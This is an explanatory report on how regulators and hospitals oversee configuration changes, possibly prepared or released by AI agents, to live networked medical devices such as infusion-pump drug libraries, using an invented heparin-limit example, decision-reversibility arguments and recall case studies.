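# Regulatory oversight of AI-driven configuration changes to live medical devices

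## What is a configuration change to a live medical device, and how does AI come to make one?

Many medical devices, such as infusion pumps, insulin pumps, ventilators, bedside monitors and some heart implants, run on software and stay connected to a network while patients depend on them. A live device is one in use on a patient or ready for the next one, rather than in development or storage. A configuration change alters the settings, limits, tables or parameters that govern how the device behaves, with or without changing its program code. A release sends that change to live devices so that it takes effect.

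The clearest example is the hospital infusion pump, which delivers fluid or medication into the body at a programmed rate. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 70% of hospital patients receive some treatment through a vein. Older pumps accepted any dose. A "smart" pump checks each entry against a drug library, a file of drugs, concentrations and dose limits. *Procurement, usability and adoption of 'smart' infusion pumps*, from an official English safety investigation by HSSIB, distinguishes soft limits, which trigger a warning the nurse can override, from hard limits, which require the nurse to enter an acceptable value. The pump also keeps an event log of drugs, doses, rates and alerts.

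The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, notes that a clinician who meets a hard limit can still bypass it by programming the drug as a basic infusion, outside the safety software.

### Four layers of configuration

The deepest layer, the device's own software and any AI model it has, belongs to the manufacturer. ICU Medical, a US pump maker, sells a cloud service called LifeShield that manages its Plum Duo and Plum Solo pumps. In its clearance summary, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) lists software updates to the pumps among the service's functions. A fault in this layer can reach every hospital that runs the same version.

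The next level up is the fleet settings, which a hospital chooses for all its devices or for those in one ward. These include alarm limits on bedside monitors and the drug library. A LifeShield library can hold 40,000 sets of rules across 40 clinical areas, which leaves many places for errors. Hospitals mostly write their own libraries, so identical pumps in two hospitals may stop different doses. HSSIB found that English hospitals built libraries to match local medication policies, and that those policies were often out of date or didn't cover how practice varied between wards.

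Other settings are specific to one patient. Boston Scientific's LUX-Dx II+ is a heart monitor that sits under the skin and records abnormal rhythms. A clinician changes its detection settings on a website, and the company's server stores the change. An app on the patient's phone collects the change on a schedule, and the implant applies it the next time it connects. The company reports a preliminary figure of 92% of changes applied within 48 hours. Abbott's *Powering Hearts* describes a similar arrangement for a rival monitor, in which the clinic is notified once the new settings take effect. The patient does not need to do anything or be near the clinic.

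In the fastest layer, a closed-loop device measures the patient's state and adjusts treatment itself within set bounds. The iLet Bionic Pancreas, for people with type 1 diabetes, combines an insulin pump, a glucose sensor and dosing software. According to the FDA's clearance announcement, the software starts from the user's body weight alone. It then raises, lowers, holds or suspends background insulin by its own calculation and commands correction and meal doses, without a clinician approving each adjustment.

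A single infusion involves all the layers. A nurse enters a rate for one patient, and the manufacturer's software checks it against the hospital's table.

### How a drug library reaches a pump

A changed library passes through several hands and machines before it governs a dose. Pharmacy Purchasing & Products' *Ask the Expert* (2018) breaks the technical part into modifying the library, finalising it, publishing it on a server, pushing it to the pumps and monitoring progress. Hospitals add their own checks. Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat (2023), in *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*, describe them at Parkview Health, an 11-hospital US group with 3,500 large pumps of one model. Put together, the sequence runs roughly like this:

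1. Someone asks for a change. At Parkview staff file a request on the intranet, for a new drug, say, or a deletion.
2. A pharmacist edits the library in the vendor's software.
3. A committee approves it. Parkview's pharmacy and therapeutics committee reviews each request.
4. Staff load the new library on a test system that no patient depends on.
5. The administrator publishes the file to a server, which offers it to the pumps over the wireless network.
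6. Each pump receives the file. By the chart in B. Braun's *Enable Successful Library Updates with Wireless Pumps* (2021), a pump that is plugged in or running an infusion will get it. One that is unplugged and switched off has to wait until power returns.
7. The pump activates the new library, usually when idle or at a restart.

That last step varies most between vendors. Some pumps, while plugged in and switched off, check for an update at intervals and have it ready when a nurse next turns them on. Others need a person to carry out the update. B. Braun's *Infusomat® SPACE Pump Wireless Drug Library Upload Process* (2017) describes a pump that flashes a file symbol when a new library is available. The nurse stops the infusion when the patient's condition allows, powers the pump off, and waits for the upload, which can take more than 30 minutes if the library is large. Two or three confirmations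 follow. If the nurse cancels partway through, the pump also loses its old library and will run only basic infusions with no dose limits.

The pumps in a fleet do not all change at once. At Parkview, about 75% have the new library within 72 hours, and staff then search for the rest in storage rooms, on ambulances and off-site. That is slower than Pharmacy Purchasing & Products thought it reasonable to expect, which was more than 90% within a day and more than 95% in two to three days. Poppe and Eckel (2011) described a wireless update of more than 1,800 pumps at an academic hospital, where the team ran two pilot tests before going live. The technology has advanced since, but Olson and Bouchard (2024), in *Optimizing the Smart Pump Drug Library Update Process*, still found prompt activation across a whole fleet hard to achieve at their own hospital, even after improving the process. They write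 that most pumps need the end user to take part.

In the meantime, two versions of the limits are in use, sometimes on the same ward. *Unintended Patient Safety Risks Due to Wireless Smart Infusion Pump Library Update* (2019) identified two infusions, one of the anaesthetic propofol and one of potassium chloride, in which pumps with outdated limits missed an alert. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that the lag can matter with drugs that leave little room for error.

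### The regulators and their vocabulary

A medical device regulator controls which devices a manufacturer may sell, and on what evidence. In the United States, the regulator is the FDA, which sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). LifeShield is in Class II, under the same regulation as infusion pumps. Many Class II devices reach the market through a 510(k), a submission showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

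In the European Union, which has no single counterpart to the FDA, private certifiers called notified bodies, supervised by national authorities, assess the manufacturers of most devices above the lowest risk class. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the device regulations and can investigate incidents. The EU and Great Britain both use four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III.

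Regulators authorise a device for an intended use, which is the purpose the manufacturer states, and its indications specify the patients and often the users. The wording can be quite narrow. The FDA cleared LifeShield's library software for pharmacists to create, edit and manage drug libraries based on the hospital's own best practices. It cleared the reporting software for viewing and analysing infusion data, on the understanding that the software makes no treatment decisions. The wording was not written for an AI agent doing the pharmacist's work, and it is unclear whether it covers one.

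Manufacturers must also run a quality management system, the documented procedures for design, change, risk, complaints and records. In its LifeShield letter, the FDA reminded ICU Medical that the company must review, approve and document design changes even when they don't need the agency's permission. That duty does not extend to a pharmacist who edits a drug library. The pharmacist is using the software as cleared, and the edit is subject only to whatever checks the hospital has set up.

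Four parties are involved. The manufacturer designs the device and obtains its authorisation. The hospital buys it, writes the library and runs the network. Clinicians prescribe, program the pump and respond to its alerts. The patient bears the consequences and, with an insulin pump at home, often operates the pump too.

### Where AI enters

AI can take four roles in a configuration change. It can suggest the change, prepare the file that contains it, release it to devices, or itself be the part that changes. As of late 2026, there are products on the market in which AI suggests changes or is the part that changes but, judging by published accounts, very few in which it prepares the file or releases the change.

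Software that suggests device settings for an individual patient has been on sale for years. Healio's *FDA grants clearance for diabetes decision support software* (2018) reported the authorisation of DreaMed Advisor Pro, an AI-based system that analyses glucose and insulin pump data and recommends new pump settings to the clinician. The FDA (2023) recorded that a later version, endo.digital, lets the physician approve, reject or change each recommendation before it goes to the patient.

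AI that suggests changes for whole fleets of devices is at an earlier stage. Brusco (2021) reported a trial run in which the company MedAware applied machine learning to 3.8 million infusions on 20,542 Baxter pumps. It found 44,819 entries that departed from common practice, a little over 1%. About a quarter of those had set off no alert, because the dose was within the library's soft limits. Baxter has since developed a similar tool. *Smart Pump Optimization Survey* (Mourad, Plopper and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, trained on millions of past infusions, that points pharmacists to possible errors and to soft limits worth adjusting, though it still describes the model as a "proposed" solution. The paper also reports a survey of 90 hospital pharmacists, nurses and informatics staff in the US and Canada. About 61% had too few resources to review their pump data, and 77% thought AI would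 be useful in updating libraries. All the authors work for Baxter, so the 77% figure deserves some caution. The 61% figure matches what hospitals report elsewhere, and it explains the appeal of these tools, since few people have time to read the logs as they accumulate.

The pump itself seems to contain no AI yet. Mamdani and colleagues, a panel of hospital pharmacists and informatics specialists, wrote in March 2026 that they knew of no AI algorithm in use in smart pumps. BD, another large pump maker, already sells an AI analytics platform that answers plain-language questions about drug stock and dispensing. The company describes connecting infusion pumps to this platform as part of a wider vision in Chain Drug Review's *BD unveils new AI-enabled solutions to drive connectivity across health care settings*.

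Having AI prepare and release the library file is still only a proposal. Mamdani and colleagues suggest AI that tracks new guidelines and recommends library updates, and they list "automated remote updates" as a remedy for outdated libraries. They also want clinicians to approve or reject the AI's recommendations, and it is not obvious how automated updates would fit with that review. Neither preparing nor releasing the file looks technically hard, since a drug library is a table of rules and LifeShield already lets staff schedule its delivery. But no pump vendor appears to offer an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps with software tools, with the authority to do both.

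Vendors are thinking about AI agents at the bedside. *From alarm fatigue to intelligent intervention* (Partovi, 2026), written by an executive at the device maker Philips, describes a future scenario in which an agent notices a slipped oxygen probe and asks the patient to adjust it. The agent does not change the monitor's settings.

It is already common for the AI in a device to be the part that changes, in one of two ways. The device may adapt during use, as the iLet algorithm does when it learns how a person responds to meals, although the FDA calls it "adaptive" and does not use the term AI. Or the manufacturer may replace the model with a new version, as with any software. Many devices could change in the second way. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative (the kind of AI that produces text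 or images, as chatbots do).

The FDA has begun to sort AI functions by how independently they act, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that sets no policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises the four levels: information that does not direct anyone, output that directs an action, action under a professional's supervision, and full autonomy. The agency would weigh each level against the harm a wrong output could do. A tool that recommends a new dose limit would sit at the second level, and one that releases the limit would sit at the third or fourth. A tool that only prepares the file is harder to place, because its level depends largely on how closely anyone reads 40,000 rules before signing. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*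 (2026) notes that the agency accepts that some agentic systems may not be subject to device regulation at all, but has not specified which ones.

### An invented example: the heparin limit

In an invented example, a hospital group has 2,000 networked infusion pumps of the same model, all using one drug library. An AI agent reads the pumps' alert logs and finds that staff keep reaching the hard limit for heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots but causes bleeding in excess. The agent proposes raising the limit. This change belongs to the fleet layer, and so far the agent has only suggested it. With access to the library software and the server, the agent could also prepare and release the change.

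Something close to the first half has happened at Parkview. Giuliano and colleagues report that the monthly pump data there showed heparin infusions programmed above the upper hard limit. This led to edits in the system, which they do not describe.

A log full of heparin alerts may mean that the limit is too low for the way doctors now prescribe, or that it is correctly catching wrong weights and misplaced decimal points. In the MedAware data, 52% of the unusual entries had run into a hard limit, so these limits do stop many unusual doses, but the figure doesn't measure how many of those doses were mistakes. If the limit really is too low, leaving it alone is also risky, because staff who tire of it can run heparin as a basic infusion with no limit.

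Mamdani and colleagues name heparin, insulin and opioids as drugs whose permitted ranges are already broad because a few patients need the extremes. They would give those patients their own limits and tighten the range for the rest, which is nearly the opposite of the agent's proposal to raise the limit for everyone.

If the group accepts the proposal and its pumps update at Parkview's pace, about 1,500 will allow the higher dose after three days, and 500 will still block it.

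## Why is releasing a change to live devices treated as a one-way decision?

Raising the heparin limit is treated as a decision that nobody can fully undo because of what can happen to patients before every pump has its old limit again. If the hospital group regrets the change, a pharmacist can put the old number back in the library within minutes, but this doesn't reverse any harm already done.

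### Where the distinction comes from

The term "one-way" comes from business. The Los Angeles Times, in *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016), quoted Bezos's account of "one-way doors", decisions that are "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible" and deserve slow, careful consultation. He wanted small groups to make reversible decisions, or "two-way doors", quickly. Bezos worried mainly about too much caution, while a hospital worries mainly about too little. In Amazon's 2015 shareholder letter he argued that large companies use the slow process for almost everything and so stop experimenting, though a footnote added that companies that habitually rush one-way decisions go extinct before they get large. In the next year's letter he asked rhetorically of reversible decisions, "so what if you're wrong?", but a wrong drug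 limit can seriously harm a patient.

Economists had worked on the same distinction since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced what is now called quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest owner, who can preserve the forest this year and still clear it next year, but cannot undo clearing it. If the owner expects to learn more about what the forest is worth, keeping the choice open has value in itself.

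*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates the value of waiting before an irreversible investment with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so a firm that builds now gives up $86. But if the factory costs less than $642, the income lost by waiting outweighs the benefit of learning the price first, and the firm should build now.

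Two qualifications from this literature matter for pumps. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) showed that the forest and factory versions of the argument are formally equivalent, and that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns something while waiting. The OECD chapter adds that irreversibility is a matter of degree. For example, a regrown forest can look much like the lost one but have a different ecology.

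### What a rollback leaves behind

Staff can republish the old drug library from the server, but they cannot take back heparin that a patient has already received. Clinicians can stop the infusion and give an antidote, but if the patient has bled into the brain, the damage may be permanent.

A bad release also affects many patients at once. A nurse who mistypes a rate endangers one person, while a wrong limit in the drug library removes the same protection from everyone on that drug. Swapping a suspect pump for the one beside it doesn't help if both have the same file. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions from 90 institutions, with a median of 223 infusions a day. Nurses programmed about 96% of all the infusions through the library.

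Rolling back the change means sending the old limit to the devices by the same route as the new one, so the lag that delayed the release also delays the rollback.

A rollback is itself a change, and it can fail. *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, an article by an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes two servers that signal to each other every five seconds to confirm they are running. An engineer lengthens the interval to ten seconds. Servers still on the old version receive no signal for more than five seconds, treat the other side as failed and close the connection. Each version works properly alone, but changing this one number causes faults both when the new version is deployed and when it is rolled back. Amazon's engineers therefore test the rollback beforehand by putting the new version on half a test fleet, then on all of it, and then rolling everything back.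 Amazon's paper on its DynamoDB database, quoted by the programmer Willison (2022), warns that the rolled-back state may differ from the original and that testing often misses the rollback procedure.

Something similar can happen with pumps if doctors start ordering heparin at doses that only the new limit allows. When the old limit returns, pumps will block those orders, including the ones for patients who need the dose, and some nurses will run the drug as a basic infusion with no limit.

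Finally, the hospital may not notice the harm. After a hard limit is raised, an entry between the old limit and the new one no longer sets off the alert. The log that prompted the AI agent's proposal will therefore show fewer heparin alerts whether or not patients are safer. A soft limit may still produce a warning, but clinicians overrode 93% of those warnings in Souza and colleagues' data.

Hospitals would then depend on staff recognising the injuries, which they often fail to do. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), traced known cases of harm among hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Half never reached the hospitals' reporting or surveillance systems, in many cases because staff did not consider them harm, and hospitals investigated few of the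 rest. TechTarget puts the share missed at 49% for October 2018, compared with 86% in the inspector general's 2012 report. That is a real improvement, but hospitals still miss too many cases for quick detection to be relied on.

Even a fault that leaves traces can take time to identify. At Parkview, the group with 3,500 pumps, software upgrades stopped electronic orders from filling in the pump's rate. Giuliano and colleagues report that inquiries about the upgrades made no progress until pump data showed 80 to 90 failures over two months and then more than 900 in the next two weeks.

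### Errors that take effect before anyone can step in

Heather Agler, a deputy office director in the FDA's device centre, described part of this problem in a presentation on 4 August 2026 about devices that act with little or no human intervention. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026) lists among the potential risks that a machine-generated error may take effect before the user can interrupt or override it. Two other listed risks make a late correction less likely. Clinicians may defer to a system even when it is wrong, and people who interact less with a device may lose track of its state or the patient's. The presentation also lists benefits, including fewer human errors under stress and less fatigue.

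She was discussing autonomous devices such as closed-loop ventilators and insulin pumps, not configuration updates, so the list applies only partly here. In a closed-loop device, the setting determines the dose without human involvement, whereas with a drug library a nurse still enters the heparin rate and may catch a mistake before pressing start. The point about lost awareness applies better, since a nurse who relies on the pump to block a tenfold error may not know that the limit has changed. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI, from the same month, raises the idea of human checkpoints before irreversible actions.

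### The heparin limit in numbers

Suppose that 100 of the group's 2,000 pumps are running heparin at any time, and that raising the limit was a mistake. Once in every 1,000 pump-hours, someone makes an entry error that the old limit would have stopped and the new one lets through. Staff take 72 hours to discover the problem, and the rollback takes another 48. The expected number of unstopped errors, meaning the average if the same thing happened many times over, is:

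100 pumps × 120 hours ÷ 1,000 = 12

Not all 12 would injure someone. The total depends on how many patients are exposed, how often errors occur, and how long it takes to detect the problem and roll back the change. The pharmacist's few minutes of editing hardly affect it.

The sum assumes that every pump receives the new limit at once and keeps it for the full five days. If pumps instead receive it steadily at Parkview's pace, reaching 75 of the 100 after three days, and then lose it steadily over the next two, the expected number falls to about 4.5. Slow detection would have a much larger effect, raising the expected number to about 149 if staff needed two months to notice.

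The error rate is invented and probably high. In data from Souza and colleagues, who all work for the pump maker Baxter, hard-limit alerts averaged 2.5% of infusions run through the library. If an infusion lasts a day, that is roughly one alert per 1,000 pump-hours. But those alerts cover all drugs, and they include doses the prescriber intended and entries so extreme that the new heparin limit would also block them.

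*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, a study of newborn intensive care, suggests a lower figure. Alerts of all kinds appeared on about 4.4% of infusion starts, and staff answered 3.1% of those alerts by reprogramming the pump. Converted in the same way, that rate would give about 0.7 expected errors instead of 12. Staff cancelled in response to another 23% of the alerts. If all of those entries were also mistakes, the expected number would be just under 6.

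### Do staged release and rollback make it reversible?

Software engineers have a good counterargument. In *Performance Tip of the Week #87*, guidance for programmers, Kennelly (2024) says most changes to settings are two-way doors because they are easy to undo. "The possibility of a bug does not make the door one-way", he writes. He argues that bugs are inevitable, that no amount of analysis removes all the risk, and that a gradual rollout with monitoring produces information that a meeting can't.

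For the pumps, this means sending the new limit first to 5% of the fleet, or 100 pumps, of which about five will be running heparin. If the limit is wrong and those five keep it for the full 120 hours, the expected number of unstopped errors is 0.6 instead of 12. This reduction depends on the group learning of the problem before it sends the limit to more pumps.

A 72-hour trial on five pumps probably won't reveal a bad limit. At one error per 1,000 pump-hours, the expected number of errors is 5 × 72 ÷ 1,000 = 0.36. If errors occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.36), or about 30%. If staff miss half of all errors, as hospitals do with harm in general, the chance that they notice one drops to about 16%.

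The number of errors therefore depends heavily on what the group does after a trial with no observed errors. Suppose it rolls back if it sees an error and otherwise releases the limit to everyone. There is then a 70% chance that the release goes ahead and leads to the full 12 errors. Including the few from the trial itself, the average is about 8.8. The three-day first stage has reduced the expected errors by roughly a quarter, rather than the 95% that the size of the trial group might suggest.

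A trial with no errors is also weak evidence about the error rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, no errors in 360 pump-hours is compatible with a true rate of about eight per 1,000 pump-hours, eight times the assumed one. The group needs about 3,000 pump-hours, or 25 days with five heparin pumps, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error at the assumed rate. If it waits that long, spots errors at once and rolls back after the first, the average total falls below two. Staging can work, but the first stage has to last long enough for the problem to show up. Using more heparin pumps would shorten the trial but expose more patients at once to an untested limit.

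The group can learn some of this without exposing patients to the new limit. Kennelly describes "dark launches", in which engineers run a new setting alongside the old one and discard its output. The group can do something similar with its existing logs by listing every heparin entry that the old limit blocked and the new one would have allowed, then checking what the nurse did next. If most of the nurses re-entered a tenth of the dose, the limit was catching slips. If they switched to a basic infusion and ran the original dose, the limit was more likely too low for current practice. The logs won't be enough to settle every case, because they don't record the nurses' reasons.

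A later Amazon shareholder letter defines a two-way door as a decision that people can reverse with "few (if any) ramifications". Changing the size of a computer's cache, one of Kennelly's examples, usually meets that definition. The heparin release does not. Releasing it in stages reduces the number of patients exposed at first, but reversing the release would not undo what happened to them.

### Waiting can do irreversible harm too

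The one-way argument is biased because it includes the harm a bad change would do to patients but omits the harm a good change would have prevented. A patient who bleeds because a needed correction was waiting for committee review is no easier to restore to health than one hurt by a bad change. The OECD chapter finds the same problem in climate policy, where spending on emissions cuts may be irreversible, but so may the warming that builds up during a delay. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that one should commit to an irreversible project only when the loss from deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

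Deferring changes to a drug library has drawbacks. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (Alamer and Alanazi, 2023) describes hospital departments that bypassed the library 34% of the time. Some limits were too restrictive, and the hospital changed the library to reduce alerts and bypassing. At Parkview, Giuliano and colleagues saw more pump programming outside the safety software during the COVID-19 pandemic, when new therapies were missing from the library. Travelling nurses new to the system arrived at the same time, so the missing entries may explain only part of the rise.

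Suppose the agent is right, and the low limit has led nurses to run 10 of the 100 heparin pumps as basic infusions. At the same error rate, there would be 0.24 unstopped errors a day on those pumps, or 12 in 50 days, with no cap on their size. If raising the limit would get nurses to use the library on those pumps again, 90 days of deliberation would allow about 22 errors, nearly twice as many as releasing a wrong limit and finding out after three days.

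This is an argument against long delays more than against review. A week spent reading the logs adds at most 1.7 errors. It prevents more errors than it adds if it stops a bad release more than about one time in seven, which seems a low threshold when a log full of alerts can be read either way. A committee that meets once a quarter and never looks at the logs is harder to defend, because errors continue while it waits and it learns nothing.

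The case for waiting is weaker when the current configuration is plainly dangerous. If a misplaced decimal point in the library allows ten times the intended dose, delay leaves patients exposed, and the correction carries comparatively little risk. Pindyck argues more generally that the greater the cost of delaying, the less irreversibility should affect the decision.

### Which changes are one-way?

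If a change could injure someone before staff can notice it and reverse it on every device, releasing it is a one-way decision for the patients exposed. This is true even when the previous configuration is easy to restore, because restoring it doesn't undo the injury.

New dosing software for a closed-loop insulin pump is the clearest example of a one-way decision, since the device may act on it within minutes and a rollback can take days. Raising the hard limit for heparin is another, even though it does harm only if someone makes an entry error. Lowering the limit is somewhat safer to try because staff discover a mistake as soon as a pump blocks a legitimate dose and the nurse calls the pharmacy, although the patient's treatment may be delayed.

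A change to the detection settings on an implanted heart monitor falls between a one-way and a two-way decision. The monitor delivers no treatment, but with a bad setting it may miss an abnormal rhythm that nobody can record afterwards. A change to one patient's infusion rate with a nurse at the bedside is often close to two-way because the nurse can see the effect and correct it quickly, unless the drug acts faster than the nurse can respond.

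Changes that reach no patient, such as a new layout for a usage report or a draft library on a test server, are two-way decisions. In the heparin example, the agent's log analysis and the file it might prepare are also two-way, because the pharmacist can delete either with almost no consequences. The decision becomes one-way when a live pump starts using the new limit.

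## What has happened when live devices were changed remotely?

Most of the public evidence about changes that went wrong comes from recalls, which manufacturers start and the FDA records. Many recalls are field corrections, in which the manufacturer repairs, adjusts or relabels devices it has already sold, or changes their software, without taking them back. The FDA grades recalls by how much harm the fault could do. Class I is the most serious grade, the reverse of the FDA's device classes, where Class I is the lowest risk.

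In most of the best-documented cases, the device stopped working, often after a change unrelated to dosing. These cases differ from the kind of failure the heparin example suggests, in which a wrong limit lets through a wrong dose.

### Files that disabled the machines reading them

The recorded case closest to the heparin release concerns the Plum 360, an infusion pump from ICU Medical. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum 360 Infusion System* (2019), a pump that downloaded and installed a new drug library could stop working and show a blank screen. The recall began on 1 August 2018 and covered 47,152 pumps in the US and Canada, running four versions of the pump's software. The FDA gives no figure for how many of these pumps failed or how many patients were harmed.

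The agency listed the cause as "software change control", which points to how the manufacturer managed changes to its own software. A pump could go blank when installing a hospital's library even if every line of the library was correct. A pharmacist who checked a new heparin limit against the guidelines would have found nothing wrong. Loading the file on a few spare pumps first might have exposed the fault, but not reliably, because the pumps apparently didn't fail every time.

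ICU Medical had no immediate fix. Its library software has an option that forces a pump to accept a new library as it powers down, and the company suggested that hospitals consider leaving this option off. Nurses could then decide whether to install the library based on the patient's situation. This made a failure at the bedside less likely, but hospitals that did so gave up a way to get new limits onto pumps quickly. The company promised a software update, and the recall closed in April 2021, almost 33 months after it began. The FDA didn't post its record of the recall until October 2019, so anyone relying on the public database learned of the fault more than a year after ICU Medical wrote to its customers.

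On 19 July 2024, a faulty configuration file disrupted ordinary computers on a far larger scale. The outage affected millions of computers running Microsoft software. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024) attributed it to an undetected error in a configuration update for Falcon, a security program made by CrowdStrike. This type of update gives the program new data without changing its code, much as a drug library does for a pump.

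Some hospitals told the AHA that day that they saw little or no effect. Others reported disruption to medical technology and communications, and delayed, diverted or cancelled procedures. Some were affected indirectly because local emergency call centres were down. Besides applying CrowdStrike's patch, staff had to restore systems by hand, which is much slower than sending out a corrected file.

Researchers later estimated the reach of the outage by probing hospitals' public-facing network connections at regular intervals. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports their finding, published in *JAMA Network Open*, that at least 759 US hospitals had interruptions and that over a fifth of the observed outages were in patient-facing services. The probes could detect that a service had stopped responding, but they couldn't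 establish whether patients were harmed, and they didn't reach pumps on wards. Falcon isn't a medical device, so the case doesn't show how often pump files fail. It is better evidence that a change to data alone can do as much damage as a change to code.

### Changes to something the device depends on

A pump can also stop because someone has changed a system it connects to. The CADD-Solis, a portable pump made by Smiths Medical, delivers pain relief, for example after surgery, in labour and in cancer care. On 10 April 2025 the company warned that the pump could lose contact with its own wireless module if a hospital switched to network settings the module couldn't handle. The pump then sounds a high-priority alarm and stops the infusion, and someone has to restart the pump to clear the alarm. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Recall* put this in the most serious category, although Smiths Medical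 had received no reports of serious injuries or deaths.

Unexpectedly losing the drug pump's wireless link halts treatment, although the FDA notes that turning the link off doesn't affect the pump's clinical operations. The agency lists the cause as software design.

The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall CADD Solis HSPCA* (2025) lists 83,833 items in the US and 71,843 elsewhere. These figures probably overstate the number at risk. In May 2026, more than 13 months after the first letter, Smiths Medical narrowed the recall to customers who use the wireless system and said that all future installations would include corrected software.

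In the meantime, the company told hospitals to test any network change with the pump before putting it into production. If the alarm kept returning, they were to restore the earlier network settings or turn off the wireless function. A rollback works well here, at least for the next patient, but it is hard to know that one is needed, because the network engineer who made the change may not know that a pain pump depends on those settings. Smiths Medical (2025) addressed its letter to directors of information technology as well as to directors of nursing, biomedical engineering and risk management. In the invented hospital group, an AI agent that controlled the wireless network but had no access to the drug library could interrupt infusions without changing any pump settings.

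Another maker's pumps had the reverse problem, in which an error in a minor device setting could affect the connection to the hospital network. In November 2025 BD wrote to customers about Alaris pump modules with a wrong date and time associated with the daylight saving adjustment. The FDA recorded that the error could disrupt the connection between the pump's control unit and the hospital network, but only in hospitals that link their pumps to electronic medical records. BD was still investigating the cause. The timestamp is not used to calculate doses, so a reviewer looking for dangerous settings would probably have passed over it.

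The most reported injuries came from a phone app. Tandem Diabetes Care makes the t:slim X2, a closed-loop insulin pump. Users can view pump data, and control some functions, from an app. On 12 February 2024 the company released version 2.7 of the app for iPhones. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* sets out what followed:

1. The app could crash, and the phone's operating system automatically restarted it.
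2. The cycle repeated, and each time the app exchanged more data with the pump over Bluetooth.
3. The extra traffic drained the pump's battery.
4. The pump could then shut down earlier than the user expected, and insulin delivery stopped.

Without insulin, blood sugar rises, and the person can develop diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal. The recall covered 85,863 devices in the US. By 15 April 2024 there were no reported deaths and 224 reported injuries, or about 26 for every 10,000 devices. That rate is rough, because some injuries will have gone unreported and some reported injuries may have had other causes.

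In its letter, Tandem asked customers to install version 2.7.1 or later, a further release instead of a return to the old version. This did not fully fix the problem, and Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) acknowledged in August that some customers' batteries were still draining too fast. The company released version 2.8.2 on 20 August, 190 days after the original update. During those months, the practical protection was advice to patients, such as charging the pump before going to sleep and carrying backup insulin supplies.

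In the heparin calculation, staff discovered the mistake within three days. Tandem began its recall 35 days after releasing the app, for a fault that drained batteries and set off low-battery alerts. If the hospital group also took 35 days to start its rollback, the same calculation gives 84 expected errors by then. A limit that is too high would probably take longer to notice than a pump that has shut down.

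### An update that patients had to visit a clinic for

The 2017 pacemaker update is the only case with published failure rates, and its designers chose not to send it remotely. St. Jude Medical, by then part of Abbott, had sold pacemakers with security weaknesses that would let an outsider with commercially available equipment change the pacing or drain the battery. About 465,000 of these pacemakers were in US patients, with no known cases of harm. The FDA approved new firmware, the software embedded in the device, on 23 August 2017.

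BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017) reprints the FDA's notice about the pacemaker update. Patients could not receive the update at home, although the pacemakers already had a home transmitter. They had to go to a clinic, where installation took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. The FDA advised doctors to record the patient's settings beforehand and check them afterwards. For patients who depended on the pacemaker for their heartbeat, it advised doctors to consider installing the update where temporary pacing was available.

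The failure rates come from St. Jude's earlier firmware updates. In 0.161% of cases the update was incomplete and the pacemaker reloaded its previous version. In 0.023% the pacemaker lost its programmed settings, and in 0.003% it stopped working altogether. If the same rates had held for all 465,000 patients, about 750 devices would have gone back to the old version, 107 would have lost their settings and 14 would have failed completely. Most of the expected failures were therefore fairly benign, because the device effectively rolled itself back. But 14 complete failures is still a lot to risk to fix a weakness that nobody was known to have exploited.

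Many patients and doctors seem to have decided against the update. Cardiovascular Business' *Can implantable CV devices be hacked?* describes a review by Bryce Alexander and colleagues at Queen's University, who found that doctors had struggled to advise patients with so little data available. In one study of 10,854 patients, only a quarter took the update. In a Canadian study of 155 patients, six (3.9%) did.

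*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* presents what appears to be the larger study as good news, since 25% of patients had the update at their next clinic visit and no pacing failures followed. The paper's alternative is surgery to replace the device, and by that standard the update was plainly a success. But the absence of failures is weaker evidence than it sounds. About 2,700 of the 10,854 patients had the update, and at a failure rate of 0.003%, only 0.08 failures would be expected. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be 44%.

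Updating devices only with a clinician present made each update safer but left most patients in both studies with the security flaw. Whether the added safety justified this depends on how likely an attack was. Alexander and colleagues thought harm would require very narrow circumstances that would be hard to reproduce. They knew of no patient injured through a security flaw in an implanted or connected device, including the infusion pump that prompted the first FDA warning of this kind because an outsider could change its dose remotely.

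### Harm from settings that stay old

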